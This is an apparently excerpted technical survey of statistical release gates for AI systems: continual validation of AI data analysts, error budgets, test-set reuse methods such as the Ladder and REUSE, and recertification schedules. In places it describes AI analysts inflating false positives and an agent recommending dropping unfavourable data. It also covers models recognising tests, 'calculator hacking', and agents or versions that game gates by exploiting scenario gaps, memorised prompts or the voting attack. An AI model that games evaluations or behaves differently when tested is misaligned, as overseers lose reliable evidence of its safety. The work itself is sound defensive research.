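An AI agent that analyses data makes statistical errors of its own, even if the gate that released it worked correctly. Sun and colleagues study two such agents, or "AI analysts". One decides whether a generic drug is *bioequivalent* to the original, meaning that the body absorbs the active substance to about the same extent. The other uses an A/B test to decide whether a shopping app should launch a new feature. Developers keep changing both analysts, and a version may be reliable in some kinds of study and unreliable in others. Sun and colleagues therefore propose a release gate, *continual validation*, that tests every version in many simulated situations and has one lifetime error budget for all versions.

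### The analyst's errors and the gate's errors

The analyst makes a *false positive* when it declares two different drugs equivalent or launches a feature that doesn't increase the share of users who buy something. By convention, this should happen in at most 5% of the studies in which a positive decision would be wrong. The gate makes a false release when it approves a version whose false-positive rate is too high. Unlike a false positive, which affects one drug or feature, a false release can affect every study until the next update.

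AI data analysts can easily exceed a 5% false-positive rate. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave eleven language models data from experiments with no true effect. The models could revise their analysis for ten rounds after seeing the results, then choose which version to report. They reported a significant effect 11.1% of the time. Even their first analyses, chosen before they saw any results, found one 7.5% of the time. Real users can make this worse. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026), in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, report that Meta's A/B-testing agent sometimes recommended removing days with unfavourable results.

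Checking each statistical tool separately isn't enough either, so the gate has to test the whole analyst. Sun and colleagues took two bioequivalence tests that each have a false-positive rate of about 5%. An analyst that tried the second test whenever the first one failed had a false-positive rate of 5.87%.

### Where the 4.52% limit comes from

Sun and colleagues want the chance of a false positive in any future study to be at most $\alpha$ = 5%, including the risk that the gate has released a faulty analyst. They set the lifetime error budget $\delta$ at 0.5%. In the worst case, a falsely released analyst gives a false positive every time. Every other released version has a false-positive rate of at most $\alpha'$, the *validation level*. The overall chance of a false positive is then at most

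$$(1-\delta)\,\alpha' + \delta.$$

Setting this equal to $\alpha$ gives

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha - \delta}{1 - \delta} = \frac{0.05 - 0.005}{0.995} \approx 0.0452.$$

The gate must therefore apply a limit of 4.52% to every version. With a lifetime budget of 1%, the limit would be 4.04%, and with a budget of 5% it would be zero, so no useful version could pass.

The 5% is an average over all possible outcomes, including the gate's own errors. The gate has at least a 99.5% chance of never making a false release, in which case the rate is at most 4.52% in every study the scenarios cover. If the gate does make a false release, the analyst's rate could be much higher than 5%, possibly for a long time.

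### One round of validation

A *scenario* specifies everything needed to simulate studies in which a positive decision would be wrong. One scenario might have 36 volunteers, a 10% dropout rate and a generic drug exactly at regulators' limit for equivalence. The gate works as follows for update number $r$.

1. It freezes the new version, including the language model, prompts, tools and code.
2. If the version uses a kind of information that the existing scenarios don't vary, the gate adds scenarios that do. They remain in place for all later versions.
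3. It fixes the number of simulated studies and gives the update this share of the lifetime budget:

$$\delta_r = \frac{6(\delta - \delta_0)}{\pi^2 r^2}.$$

4. It simulates new studies in every scenario, then runs both the new version and a fixed *reference analysis* on them.
5. For each scenario, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate. The chance that this bound is below the true rate is at most $\delta_r$.
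6. It releases the version if every bound is at most 4.52%. Otherwise the current version stays. The developer sees the result, and the share is gone either way.

The gate reserves $\delta_0$ = 0.1% for errors in measuring the reference analysis. It divides the other 0.4% among the updates using the $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ schedule described earlier, with 0.24% for the first, 0.06% for the second and 0.0024% for the tenth. The bounds come directly from the binomial distribution, so they are valid for any planned number of simulated studies, provided the gate completes them all. Stopping early because the results look good would invalidate the bounds.

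Like any gate where every criterion must pass, this one doesn't divide $\delta_r$ again among the scenarios. Sun and colleagues do divide $\delta_0$ among the scenarios in which they measure the reference analysis's error rates by simulation. The gate uses those rates in all later tests, so they must all be correct at once.

### Why later updates need only slightly more simulation

The reference analysis is a standard statistical test, run at a level below 4.52%. In the product experiments the level is 4%. For any new version,

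$$\text{new rate} = \text{reference rate} + \text{added false positives} - \text{removed false positives}.$$

The gate runs both analyses on the same simulated studies, so it only has to count the studies in which they disagree.

Suppose a new version never adds a false positive, and the reference rate is 4%. After $m$ simulated studies, the upper bound on the rate of added false positives is $1-(\delta_r/4)^{1/m}$, by the same calculation as for clean trials. (The gate calculates several bounds for each scenario, and this one gets a quarter of the update's share.) The version passes once the bound is no larger than the margin between 4% and 4.52%:

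$$m \ge \frac{\ln(4/\delta_r)}{-\ln(1-0.0052)}.$$

The first update needs 1,414 studies per scenario. Since $\delta_r$ shrinks in proportion to $1/r^2$, its logarithm changes slowly, so each tenfold increase in the number of updates adds only about 880 studies, and the thousandth update needs 4,050. If the gate also divided each share among the 64 scenarios in the product example, the first update would need about 2,200 studies per scenario and provide no additional protection.

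Without the reference analysis, a version with a false-positive rate of 4% would need 28,008 studies per scenario for a 90% chance of passing. In 1,414 studies, it would make about 57 false positives on average, while a version exactly at the limit would make about 64. That difference of seven is no larger than ordinary random variation.

How many studies the reference saves depends on how closely the new version resembles it. If the new version adds false positives in 1.2% of studies and removes them in another 1.2%, the test needs about 22,900 studies, almost as many as without a reference. The gate therefore calculates the bound both with and without the reference and uses the lower one. Because the reference never changes, small increases in the false-positive rate can't accumulate from version to version, as they do in bio-creep.

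### Testing the code instead of the language model

In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues simulated 500,000 studies per scenario for each update. A complete run of their bioequivalence agent costs about $1.50, so testing this way would cost about $750,000 for one scenario and about $700 million for the full set of 936.

They avoid this by letting the language model choose only which analysis to run, while fixed code does the calculations and makes the decision. The gate then tests a rule that gives a positive decision whenever *any* permitted analyses would. However the model chooses among the analyses, it can't make more false positives than this rule. Once the rule passes, a developer can replace the language model or edit its prompt without another test, as long as the permitted analyses stay the same.

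Fixed code alone doesn't keep the error rate low. Meta's agent also uses code for the calculations in its reports, but its users need only seconds to request a new metric or time period. Daley and colleagues quote a user who asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant effect. If an analyst could launch a feature because any one such period did, the rule that combines all the permitted analyses would probably fail validation.

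In the bioequivalence experiment, only one path could lead to a positive decision, and every other path led to a negative decision or referred the study to a human. The experiment therefore mainly tests changes to statistical rules, not the judgement of a language model. Sun and colleagues also ran the full agent on 14 simulated studies, most of them close to the decision boundary, and its results matched the code's every time. Fourteen matches are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 19%, so the guarantee depends on software that confines the model to the permitted paths.

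### Five ways to approve updates

In both experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer. It proposed one update in each of ten rounds, either changing a setting or writing a new decision rule, and it saw how its earlier proposals had fared. Sun and colleagues compared five methods, with twenty runs each:

- *No validation* releases every working update.
- The *static benchmark* tests every update on the same stored simulations, with 95% confidence each time.
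- The *improvement test* releases an update if it increases power, without checking false positives.
- *Learn then Test* checks a fixed menu of configurations once, before the first update.
- *Continual validation* tests each update on new simulations.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for choosing the settings of a trained model. The null hypothesis for each setting is that its risk exceeds the limit. The developer can test the settings with a Bonferroni correction or with gate-keeping in a fixed order. With the chosen probability, every setting that passes has a risk within the limit. The developer can then pick any of them, even by comparing their performance on the same data. Sun and colleagues used the fixed order, with 320 configurations for drugs and 384 for product features. The method can't approve a decision rule that nobody had thought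 of when the developer listed the settings.

The table gives the results, with average power after the last round shown as a percentage of the oracle's. The *oracle* is an idealised gate that has each version's error rate and power from separate large simulations.

| Method | Drugs: runs that released a version above 5% | Drugs: highest false-positive rate | Drugs: power | Features: runs that released a version above 5% | Features: highest false-positive rate | Features: power |
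|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No validation | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 129% | 12 of 20 | 18.3% | 107% |
| Static benchmark | 4 of 20 | 6.0% | 90% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 98% |
| Improvement test | 20 of 20 | 9.8% | 134% | 19 of 20 | 81.7% | 255% |
| Learn then Test | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 52% | 0 of 20 | 4.3% | 80% |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 82% | 0 of 20 | 4.4% | 96% |

The improvement test did worse than no test in the product experiment. An analyst can detect more good features by launching more features, so selecting for power also selected for false positives. The version with a rate of 81.7% checked the data every day and launched if any of several metrics or user groups looked good.

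Continual validation never released a version above 4.52% in either experiment. Twenty runs without such a release are too few to confirm a 0.5% lifetime risk, so that figure rests on the proof. The final versions detected 55% of equivalent drugs on average, compared with 67% for the oracle. For product features, the figures were 20% and 21%. Learn then Test was equally safe but had less power because it couldn't release new rules. Under continual validation, such rules made up 32% of the proposed updates for drugs and 21% for features.

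The developer made good use of rejections. In one product run, it proposed checking the data every day, which the gate rejected with an upper bound of 17%. The developer later wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only for p-values below 0.0004 and used a cut-off of 0.0414 on the last day. This rule, which is alpha-spending within a single experiment, passed.

The gate also blocked few versions that were clearly good. In the drug experiment, it rejected 81 of 198 updates, of which 62 were above the limit and 19 were too close to the limit to classify. Simulating more studies reduced the problem of blocking good versions. Increasing the number of studies per scenario from 100,000 to 500,000 raised the final power from 74% to 82% of the oracle's. With 500,000 studies per scenario, each validation of a drug analyst took about 18 minutes on one graphics processor.

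### Why the static benchmark failed only once

The static benchmark worked well for product features. Six updates would have raised the false-positive rate above 5%, all in scenarios that the benchmark included.

The stored benchmark for drugs had no scenarios at exactly the threshold where European regulators change the limits for equivalence. They widen these limits if absorption of the original drug varies by more than 30% within the same person. When the true variation is close to 30%, a study can measure a higher value by chance and wrongly apply the wider limits. Every released version whose error rate exceeded 5% did so at this threshold. Continual validation adds scenarios there as soon as an update uses the measured variation.

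This difference comes from the added scenarios, not from the new data or the shrinking error shares. With 500,000 studies per scenario, the standard error is about 0.03 percentage points, so a version with a 5% rate would almost never pass, whatever the confidence level. The lifetime budget matters mainly for versions with rates just above 4.52%, or when a developer can run far fewer simulations. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much the budget helps in practice.

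### Studies outside the scenarios

The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the gate has tested. Sun and colleagues also measured the released versions' false-positive rates in scenarios that no method had used. The rate was at most 4.4% in all 116 scenarios for product features, and at most 5% in at least 666 of the 690 for drugs. The highest rate was 5.8%, in simulations where volunteers with unusually high or low first measurements were more likely to drop out. The validation scenarios contained only random dropout, so more testing on them would not have revealed the higher rate.

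A developer could also exploit gaps between the scenarios. The fixed scenarios included only groups of 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, so Sun and colleagues wrote four updates that behaved like the current version at those sizes but applied looser rules at some or all others. The gate released all four in each of three runs, and the false-positive rate reached 9.8%. When the gate also drew random scenarios after freezing each version, it rejected all four every time.

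In the first round, it drew 113 random scenarios. If a version exceeds the limit in more than 5% of the scenarios that the gate might draw, the chance that all 113 miss them is at most

$$0.95^{113} \approx 0.3\%.$$

These possible misses need their own error budget, which Sun and colleagues set at another 0.5% over all updates. With Claude as the developer, final power was 79% of the oracle's instead of 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. But random scenarios help only with situations that the simulator can produce, and it still couldn't produce dropout that depends on a volunteer's measurements.

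The guarantee also assumes that each study gets only one run. If a user ran an analyst with a 4.52% false-positive rate ten times and kept any positive result, the rate could rise to 37%.

### When the model recognises a simulation

Sun and colleagues assume that a version can't distinguish simulated studies from real ones. A developer can largely check this for fixed statistical code by inspecting what the code reads. The assumption is harder to trust for a language model that makes the decisions itself.

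In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), twelve models had to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. These scores don't measure whether models act differently when they recognise a test.

*SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, 24% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, and the study found no systematic influence on outcomes. A model that believes its actions have no real consequences may also behave worse during a test than it would after release. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) found that most of the tested models often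 considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

### Which safety criteria could a developer simulate?

The method works for data analysts because the simulator sets the true effect of each feature. If the effect is zero, every launch is a mistake, so nobody has to judge the result. Some safety criteria can also be scored against a known answer. A developer could plant bugs in a program and count how often a coding agent reports that everything works, or give a shopping agent a spending limit and count violations. The scenarios could vary the size of the program, the wording of the instructions and the tools available.

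Such tests of coding agents may need far fewer simulations than the tests of data analysts did, because a good coding agent's rate of false reports could be far below the limit. A good data analyst deliberately operates close to its false-positive limit, since a stricter test would miss more useful drugs and features. A coding agent has no comparable reason to make false reports that often.

Harmful answers are harder to test for, because a grader has to decide what counts as harmful and the developer has to know what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest existing method, from OpenAI, in which a new model writes the next response in real conversations with an earlier model. This made the test much harder for models to recognise, and their awareness of being tested was close to that in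 real use. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. For "calculator hacking", the researchers' term for one way of cheating on tasks, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 could have released this model with high confidence. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Confidence bounds don't cover such differences, however many conversations a developer simulates.

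A developer could allow for a 21-fold underestimate by requiring the simulated rate to be 21 times lower than the real limit. For a limit of 0.1%, a test at the 5% level would then take about 63,000 clean trials instead of 2,995. Even this margin wouldn't cover deliberate misuse, because attackers change their methods once a defence works and look for requests that the developer didn't simulate.

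## Testing successive versions on the same data

Most of the guarantees described so far require new test data for every version, which can be expensive. A test set for software that reads brain scans, for example, needs a confirmed diagnosis for every patient. Developers therefore often reuse the same test set for the next version. If they have learned anything from the earlier results, the next version may perform better on the test set than in real use, and an error budget alone no longer protects them.

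### Why a stricter test level doesn't help

Suppose a version recognises 299 stored test prompts, refuses all of them, and gives harmful answers to everything else. It passes the test every time. It would still pass if the stored set grew to 3,747 prompts, enough for the fiftieth version under the halving schedule, as long as it recognised those too. The union bound still holds, but it adds up the tests' true error rates, and this test's true error rate is 100%, whatever level the developer assigned to it. This can happen without cheating if stored prompts end up in a model's training data.

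Selecting the best of several noisy scores has a milder effect. Suppose a developer builds twenty versions before seeing any scores, each version can solve 80% of all possible tasks, and the developer tests them all on the same 400 tasks. Each score has a standard error of two percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the twenty scores averages about 83.7%. Running that version again on the same tasks repeats the lucky result, while 400 new tasks would give about 80%. A Bonferroni correction for twenty tests accounts for this selection because none of the versions were built in response to the scores.

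Dividing the test level by the number of tests doesn't deal with versions built from earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions, which rank teams by their scores on hidden answers. The simulation has 12,000 yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which are used for the public leaderboard. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score better than half, and takes a majority vote among them. With 400 random submissions, the vote would be right on about 57% of the leaderboard questions. The chance of doing that well by pure guessing is less than 1 in $10^{18}$, so dividing the test level by 401, for the 400 submissions and the vote, wouldn't stop the attack. On the other 8,000 questions, the vote is right only half the time.

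### Two early methods: noise and a leaderboard

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a *reusable holdout*, a test set that developers can query only through a program called Thresholdout. When a developer asks for a model's average score, the program compares the scores on the training data and the test data. If they are close, it returns the training score, so the developer learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one from an "overfitting budget". The program stops answering when the budget is used up. The noise hides the influence of any single test case, which keeps the developer from fitting a model to the test cases.

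Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. An attacker therefore learns nothing from the many small differences between random submissions. The parameter-free version resisted the voting attack well, while the ordinary leaderboard reported a strongly inflated score. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. The ordinary leaderboard showed little overfitting there, so the attack's result should not be read as typical.

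Both methods' guarantees require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants 100 scores to be within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence. If all 100 models are fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,660 test cases. For models chosen adaptively, the Ladder's theorem requires several hundred thousand, and it guarantees the accuracy of only the best score so far. The simpler of Thresholdout's two bounds requires about 55 million if ten of the questions may reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues note that tighter constants are possible, but a hospital won't have nearly that many patients.

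### A tree of possible versions

A release gate can reveal much less than a score. In Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, the developer learns only whether the gate approved each version. (Jean Feng also worked on the approval policies for medical software described earlier.)

With so little feedback, it is possible to count everything the developer might do. There is one first version. The second can depend on whether the gate approved the first, so there are two possible second versions, then four possible third versions, and so on. Over $T$ rounds the tree contains

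$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{T-1} = 2^T - 1$$

possible versions. The developer's strategy determines all of them before anyone uses the test set, so none depends on the test data except through the path of approvals and refusals. An ordinary test of each one is therefore valid. If the test levels across the whole tree add up to 5%, the chance that any unacceptable version in it would pass is at most 5%. The developer follows only one path and never builds most of these versions, but a false approval on that path is also a false approval in the tree.

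The simplest correction is to apply Bonferroni to the whole tree. The table compares this with using fresh prompts for every version, assuming a total error of 5%, a 1% harm limit and no failures allowed.

| Versions planned | Possible versions in the tree | Test level for each | Stored prompts needed | Fresh prompts needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 0.16% | 640 | 2,295 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.005% | 988 | 5,280 |
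| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.000005% | 1,678 | 11,940 |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | almost zero | 3,747 | 34,400 |

The tree doubles in size with every round, but this adds only about 69 prompts each time, as under the halving schedule. The longer test blocks more good versions. With twenty planned versions, a version with a true harm rate of 0.1% passes 19% of the time, compared with 55% on fresh prompts.

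Reuse reduces the number of test cases needed, but it also increases the number of answers, because every version has to answer the whole stored set. Twenty versions produce 33,560 answers, compared with 11,940 for fresh prompts. For software that reads scans, the diagnoses are expensive and running the software is cheap, so reuse saves most of the cost. For a chatbot whose answers need human graders, reuse would nearly triple the grading.

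### Recovering power

A Bonferroni correction over the tree assigns most of the allowed error rate to versions that nobody will build. Feng and colleagues recover some of it by *recycling*. When a version passes the gate, its test level goes to the versions that could come next, as in online fallback. In their simulations, 80% of that level goes to the next version, 80% of the remainder goes to the version that would follow if that one fails, and so on.

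Correlation between versions' results also allows higher cut-offs. Suppose two versions in a row each have a 1% share and their results always agree. If the first fails with a cut-off of 1%, the second can have a cut-off of 2%, because the only new chance of an error is a p-value between 1% and 2%. With independent results, the second cut-off would be only about 1.01%. Repeated analyses of a single drug trial can use higher cut-offs for the same reason. Feng and colleagues apply this to each run of refusals between two approvals, because the gate has tested all those versions and the similarity of their results can be measured.

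Their most powerful method requires the developer to write down an update plan in advance, such as refitting the same model each month on all the data so far. The gate also scores the planned versions but never reveals the results. If a real version closely resembles the planned one, a lucky result for one usually means a lucky result for the other. The gate already allows for luck in the planned version, so it can loosen the cut-off for the real one. The drawback is that the developer must build a second series of models that nobody will use.

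The first simulation modeled a developer who tries to overfit. The test set had 100 cases, and the starting model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were unacceptable. The developer altered the weights of irrelevant variables and pushed further in the same direction after each approval. A gate that tested every change at the 10% significance level approved at least one bad change in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, its approvals implied that the model's AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had fallen by 0.025 on average. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) All the corrected methods kept the chance of a bad approval within the permitted 10%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing data, though, because fifty uncorrected tests on fresh data would also make errors likely.

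In another simulation, the developer retrained a model on a growing dataset and could submit up to 15 versions for testing on the same 800 cases.

| Method | Average number of versions approved |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni over the tree | 2 |
| With recycling | 4.5 |
| With recycling and correlation between tested versions | 5 |
| With recycling and a written update plan | 5.5 |

The final model had an average AUC of 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with plain Bonferroni. Recycling accounted for most of the extra approvals, and it is much simpler than the other two additions. The methods ranked in the same order when Feng and colleagues predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead from real intensive care records. With 500 hospital admissions as the test set, the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

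### REUSE: an unlimited series on one test set

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) extends this approach to self-improving agents. Its gate, REUSE, doesn't need a planned number of rounds. In each round, the agent proposes up to $K$ candidates, and the gate compares them with the incumbent on the same stored tasks. The agent learns only which candidate the gate promoted, if any. It can use separate development data without restriction.

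REUSE sorts the possible histories by the number of promotions. If there were $p$ promotions in the first $t-1$ rounds, there are $\binom{t-1}{p}$ ways to choose the rounds in which they happened and $K^p$ ways to choose the winning candidates. Each comparison in round $t$ therefore gets the level

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}.$$

The extra factor of $K$ accounts for the candidates in the current round. Over all rounds, histories and candidates, these levels add up to at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 5% and one candidate per round, the level in the tenth round is 0.023% if the gate has promoted nothing, and 0.0001% after two promotions. The level is lower after two promotions because nine rounds have many more possible histories with two promotions than with none.

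The procedure uses half of each significance level for the test, which counts only tasks that exactly one of the two versions solves. It uses the other half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With 95% probability, every promoted version is truly better than the one before, and the total improvement is at least the sum of these lower bounds. The sum can be far below the true improvement. In ten runs with 2,000 stored tasks, it averaged 0.74 points, while the measured improvement averaged 6.38.

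As the levels fall, small improvements become undetectable. Suppose the test set has 2,000 tasks and two versions get different results on 10% of them. With one candidate per round, the paper's approximate formula gives a smallest detectable gain of 2.3 points in the first round and 6.3 points by the fiftieth, after ten promotions. Detecting smaller gains at that stage requires a larger or newer test set.

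Some of this strictness is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of gates with scores between 0 and 1, an agent can almost certainly force a false promotion if the required evidence grows too slowly with the number of promotions. The proof uses a slower version of the voting attack, in which the agent attaches a useless change to each small but genuine improvement. The agent learns from the promotions which useless changes happen to do well on the stored tasks, then combines those changes into a candidate that looks better but isn't. The proof doesn't cover every possible gate for tasks scored as pass or fail.

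### What REUSE achieved in live runs

The experiments used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round, and there were 30 runs for each size of test set. The researchers measured true gains on 50,000 other examples and counted a promotion as false if the true gain was zero or negative. *Best score* and *Elite* both promote the highest-scoring candidate if it beats the incumbent, but they differ in which earlier version the language model edits. Of the other two comparison gates, one tests each candidate at the 5% significance level, and the other divides 5% among all 1,600 possible tests.

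| Gate | False promotions, 2,000 tasks | Final gain, points | False promotions, 10,000 tasks | Final gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Elite | 89 | 6.72 | 59 | 6.85 |
| 5% for each candidate | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided by 1,600 | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 tasks, 20.7% of Elite's 429 promotions were false, compared with none of REUSE's 97. REUSE's final gain was 0.02 points below the best gate's with 2,000 tasks and 0.04 points below with 10,000, and both differences are well within random variation. Thirty runs without a false promotion are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5% per run, so the runs alone can't confirm the 5% guarantee, which depends on the proof.

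Much of this result comes from how rarely REUSE used the test set. The agent developed its changes on 20,000 separate examples and submitted only those that looked clearly better there. It averaged 4.3 submissions per 200 rounds in the ten additional runs. Its test levels weren't especially lenient. On a fourth submission after two promotions, with one candidate at a time, the level is about 0.0035%, almost the same as the 0.0031% from dividing 5% by 1,600. REUSE did much better than the gate with the 0.0031% level because it saved its tests for large improvements. When the researchers made a variant of REUSE use the test set in every round, it promoted only one version per run with 2,000 tasks, compared with about three in the main experiment.

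The harm from reuse was also modest here. The best-score gate made many false promotions but finished with as large a gain as REUSE, and its stored tasks overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. Some false promotions lowered accuracy by about a point, a loss that later rounds could repair. Sun and colleagues haven't tested REUSE on safety measures, where repair may come too late.

The researchers weakened the screening so that more bad candidates reached the final test, to check that the test had an effect. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better than the incumbent. Without the test, the agent made six false promotions in ten runs, though its final performance was similar.

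### Updating the winner of a selection

A developer often picks the best of several models on a test set and then updates the winner to improve it. The winner's score is probably too high, an effect called the *winner's curse*, so the usual advice is to compare the update with the winner on new data. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) proves that the developer can sometimes reuse the old data safely. The test measures the update's score minus the winner's score, so if luck inflated the winner's score, the update has to beat a higher score.

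For tasks scored as right or wrong, they prove that a developer has at most a 5% chance of approving an update that is no better than the winner, whichever model won and however similar the candidates are. Reusing tasks also saves evaluations, because the developer has already stored the winner's answers. With 256 new model runs, the developer can compare the two models on 256 old tasks but only 128 new ones.

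In the main experiments, the extra comparisons brought no clear gain in accuracy. On a set of banking questions, average accuracy after the gate's decisions was 79.01% with reuse and 78.79% with new data. On a word-inflection task, it was 62.04% with reuse and 62.27% with new data. Reuse showed a larger benefit in an earlier set of 112 updates, all of which improved performance on separate test data. The gate approved 99 of them with reuse and 86 with new data, but Chen and Li made this comparison retrospectively.

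The developer must fix the method for making the update before seeing the selection data, and Chen and Li give an example in which the guarantee fails without this condition. The guarantee covers only one update, so a series of updates would still need a lifetime error budget and a way to handle further reuse of the data. It also doesn't apply to tests against a fixed safety limit. If a developer picks the version with the fewest harmful answers and then compares that same result with a 1% limit, luck makes a false release more likely, because the test doesn't subtract an inflated score that would offset the luck.

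### What the developer may learn, and at what cost

| Option | What the developer may learn | Test data needed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh data each time | Everything, after the decision | A new set for every version | The new cases resemble real use |
| Approved or not | One answer per version | One set, larger for a longer series | Nothing else leaks |
| The Ladder | The best score, when it clearly improves | One very large set | All scores go through the Ladder |
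| Added noise | Noisy scores | One very large set | The overfitting budget lasts |
| Correction for overlap | Everything | One set | The assumed bias is large enough |

Fresh data is the best choice when it is easy to produce, as with the AI data analysts, whose gate simulates new studies after freezing each version. It also lets developers read every failed answer and fix the cause. TRUST's correction for reused tasks allows the same feedback without new data, but its guarantee depends on a bias that nobody knows how to estimate, which makes it a weak basis for a release when the possible harm is severe.

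Approval-only feedback is useful when test cases are scarce because it needs far less data than adding noise or using a leaderboard. Developers can still study failures on a separate development set, as the agents under REUSE did. The main difficulty is keeping the stored set secret, because an engineer who reads even one failed transcript from it learns more than the proof allows.

Even a short failure report can greatly increase the number of prompts needed. If a gate with twenty criteria reveals which ones a version failed, there are about a million possible reports per round, compared with two if it reveals only whether the version passed. Under the zero-failure rule with a 1% limit, applying Bonferroni over the resulting tree for ten versions would require about 12,700 stored prompts per criterion, compared with 988 if the gate reveals only its decision.

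## Recertifying a deployed system after each withdrawal

A system that has passed a release gate may have to pass again because its approval expires, its developer changes it, or it starts to fail more often. Each retest gives an unacceptable system another chance to pass. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, John deVadoss proposes a type of certificate for this situation and compares three ways of setting the test level for each retest. All the evidence comes from calculations and simulations, not from real AI systems.

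### What the certificate claims

A *conformance claim* is a claim that one frozen configuration has an average failure rate below a threshold $\tau$ over a declared mix of uses, for example 70% billing questions and 30% complaints. It includes a test level $\alpha$, the number of tasks after which the certificate expires, and a *fallback*, such as human staff. The fallback takes over when the certificate expires, the configuration changes, or monitoring raises an alarm.

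To certify the system, an auditor runs $n$ new trials drawn from the declared mix and counts the failures, $k$. The upper confidence bound $U$ is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\alpha.$$

The system passes if $U$ is at most $\tau$. With 400 trials, a 5% limit and a 2.5% test level, it can fail up to 11 trials and still pass. A system with a true failure rate of 2% passes 89% of the time, and one with a rate of exactly 5% passes 1.9% of the time.

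Because the developer declares the mix of uses, it can claim that users mostly ask for easy tasks. In 500 simulated cases with eight kinds of use, systems that were over the limit passed 45.7% of the time when developers could declare whatever suited them, compared with 0.2% when they declared honestly. The proposed remedy is a fine that grows with the gap between declared and actual use. When the fine was weighted at ten times the value of a certificate, the rate fell to 0.2%. The fine requires someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider, to be able to observe actual use.

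A certificate also describes the system only as it was during the audit. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) handle this for robots in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* by testing against a stricter limit than the one that must hold later. The gap between the two limits leaves room for the risk to rise, if the developer knows how far it can rise. An auditor could likewise test against 4% to keep a system below 5%. With 400 trials, this would allow only 8 failures, and the system with a 2% failure rate would pass 59% of the time instead of 89%.

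Monitoring can catch larger changes. In the simulations, when the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm after 55 tasks on average. After a jump to 8%, it raised an alarm within 1,000 tasks in only 45% of runs.

Under the EU AI Act, certificates from *notified bodies*, the independent organisations that assess some high-risk systems, last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and an extension requires a new assessment, according to the European Commission's *Article 44* page. deVadoss is therefore wrong, for these certificates, that nothing in the Act specifies how long a claim about a system holds. But the article sets no limit on the errors that repeated assessments can accumulate.

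### Three schedules for coming back

The three schedules all start from an error limit of 5%, but each limits something different.

- *Halving* is the alpha-spending schedule that starts at 2.5%. It limits the chance of ever certifying an unacceptable system to 5%.
- *Fixed reset* tests at the full 5% every time. DeVadoss calls this the de facto practice. It limits the error of each test but not of the series.
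- *Alpha-investing* earns back some error budget with each certification. It limits a ratio to 5%, namely the expected number of false certifications divided by the expected number of all certifications plus 0.95.

The main simulation ran 5,000 series of 24 certifications, each with a 400-trial audit. At each certification, the system had a 70% chance of being acceptable and was otherwise unacceptable. Acceptable systems had a failure rate of 2%. The table shows the results when unacceptable systems had a failure rate exactly at the 5% limit.

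| Schedule | Series with a false certification | Ratio limited by alpha-investing | Acceptable systems certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% |
| Fixed reset | 23.1% | 1.6% | 94% |
| Alpha-investing | 33.8% | 2.7% | 92% |

When the unacceptable systems had a failure rate of 8%, fewer than one series in a thousand contained a false certification under any schedule.

Fixed reset did better than alpha-investing in every column. Because most systems passed, alpha-investing built up a large budget and often tested at levels above 5%. Its results imply that a borderline system passed about 6% of the time on average, compared with 3.6% under fixed reset.

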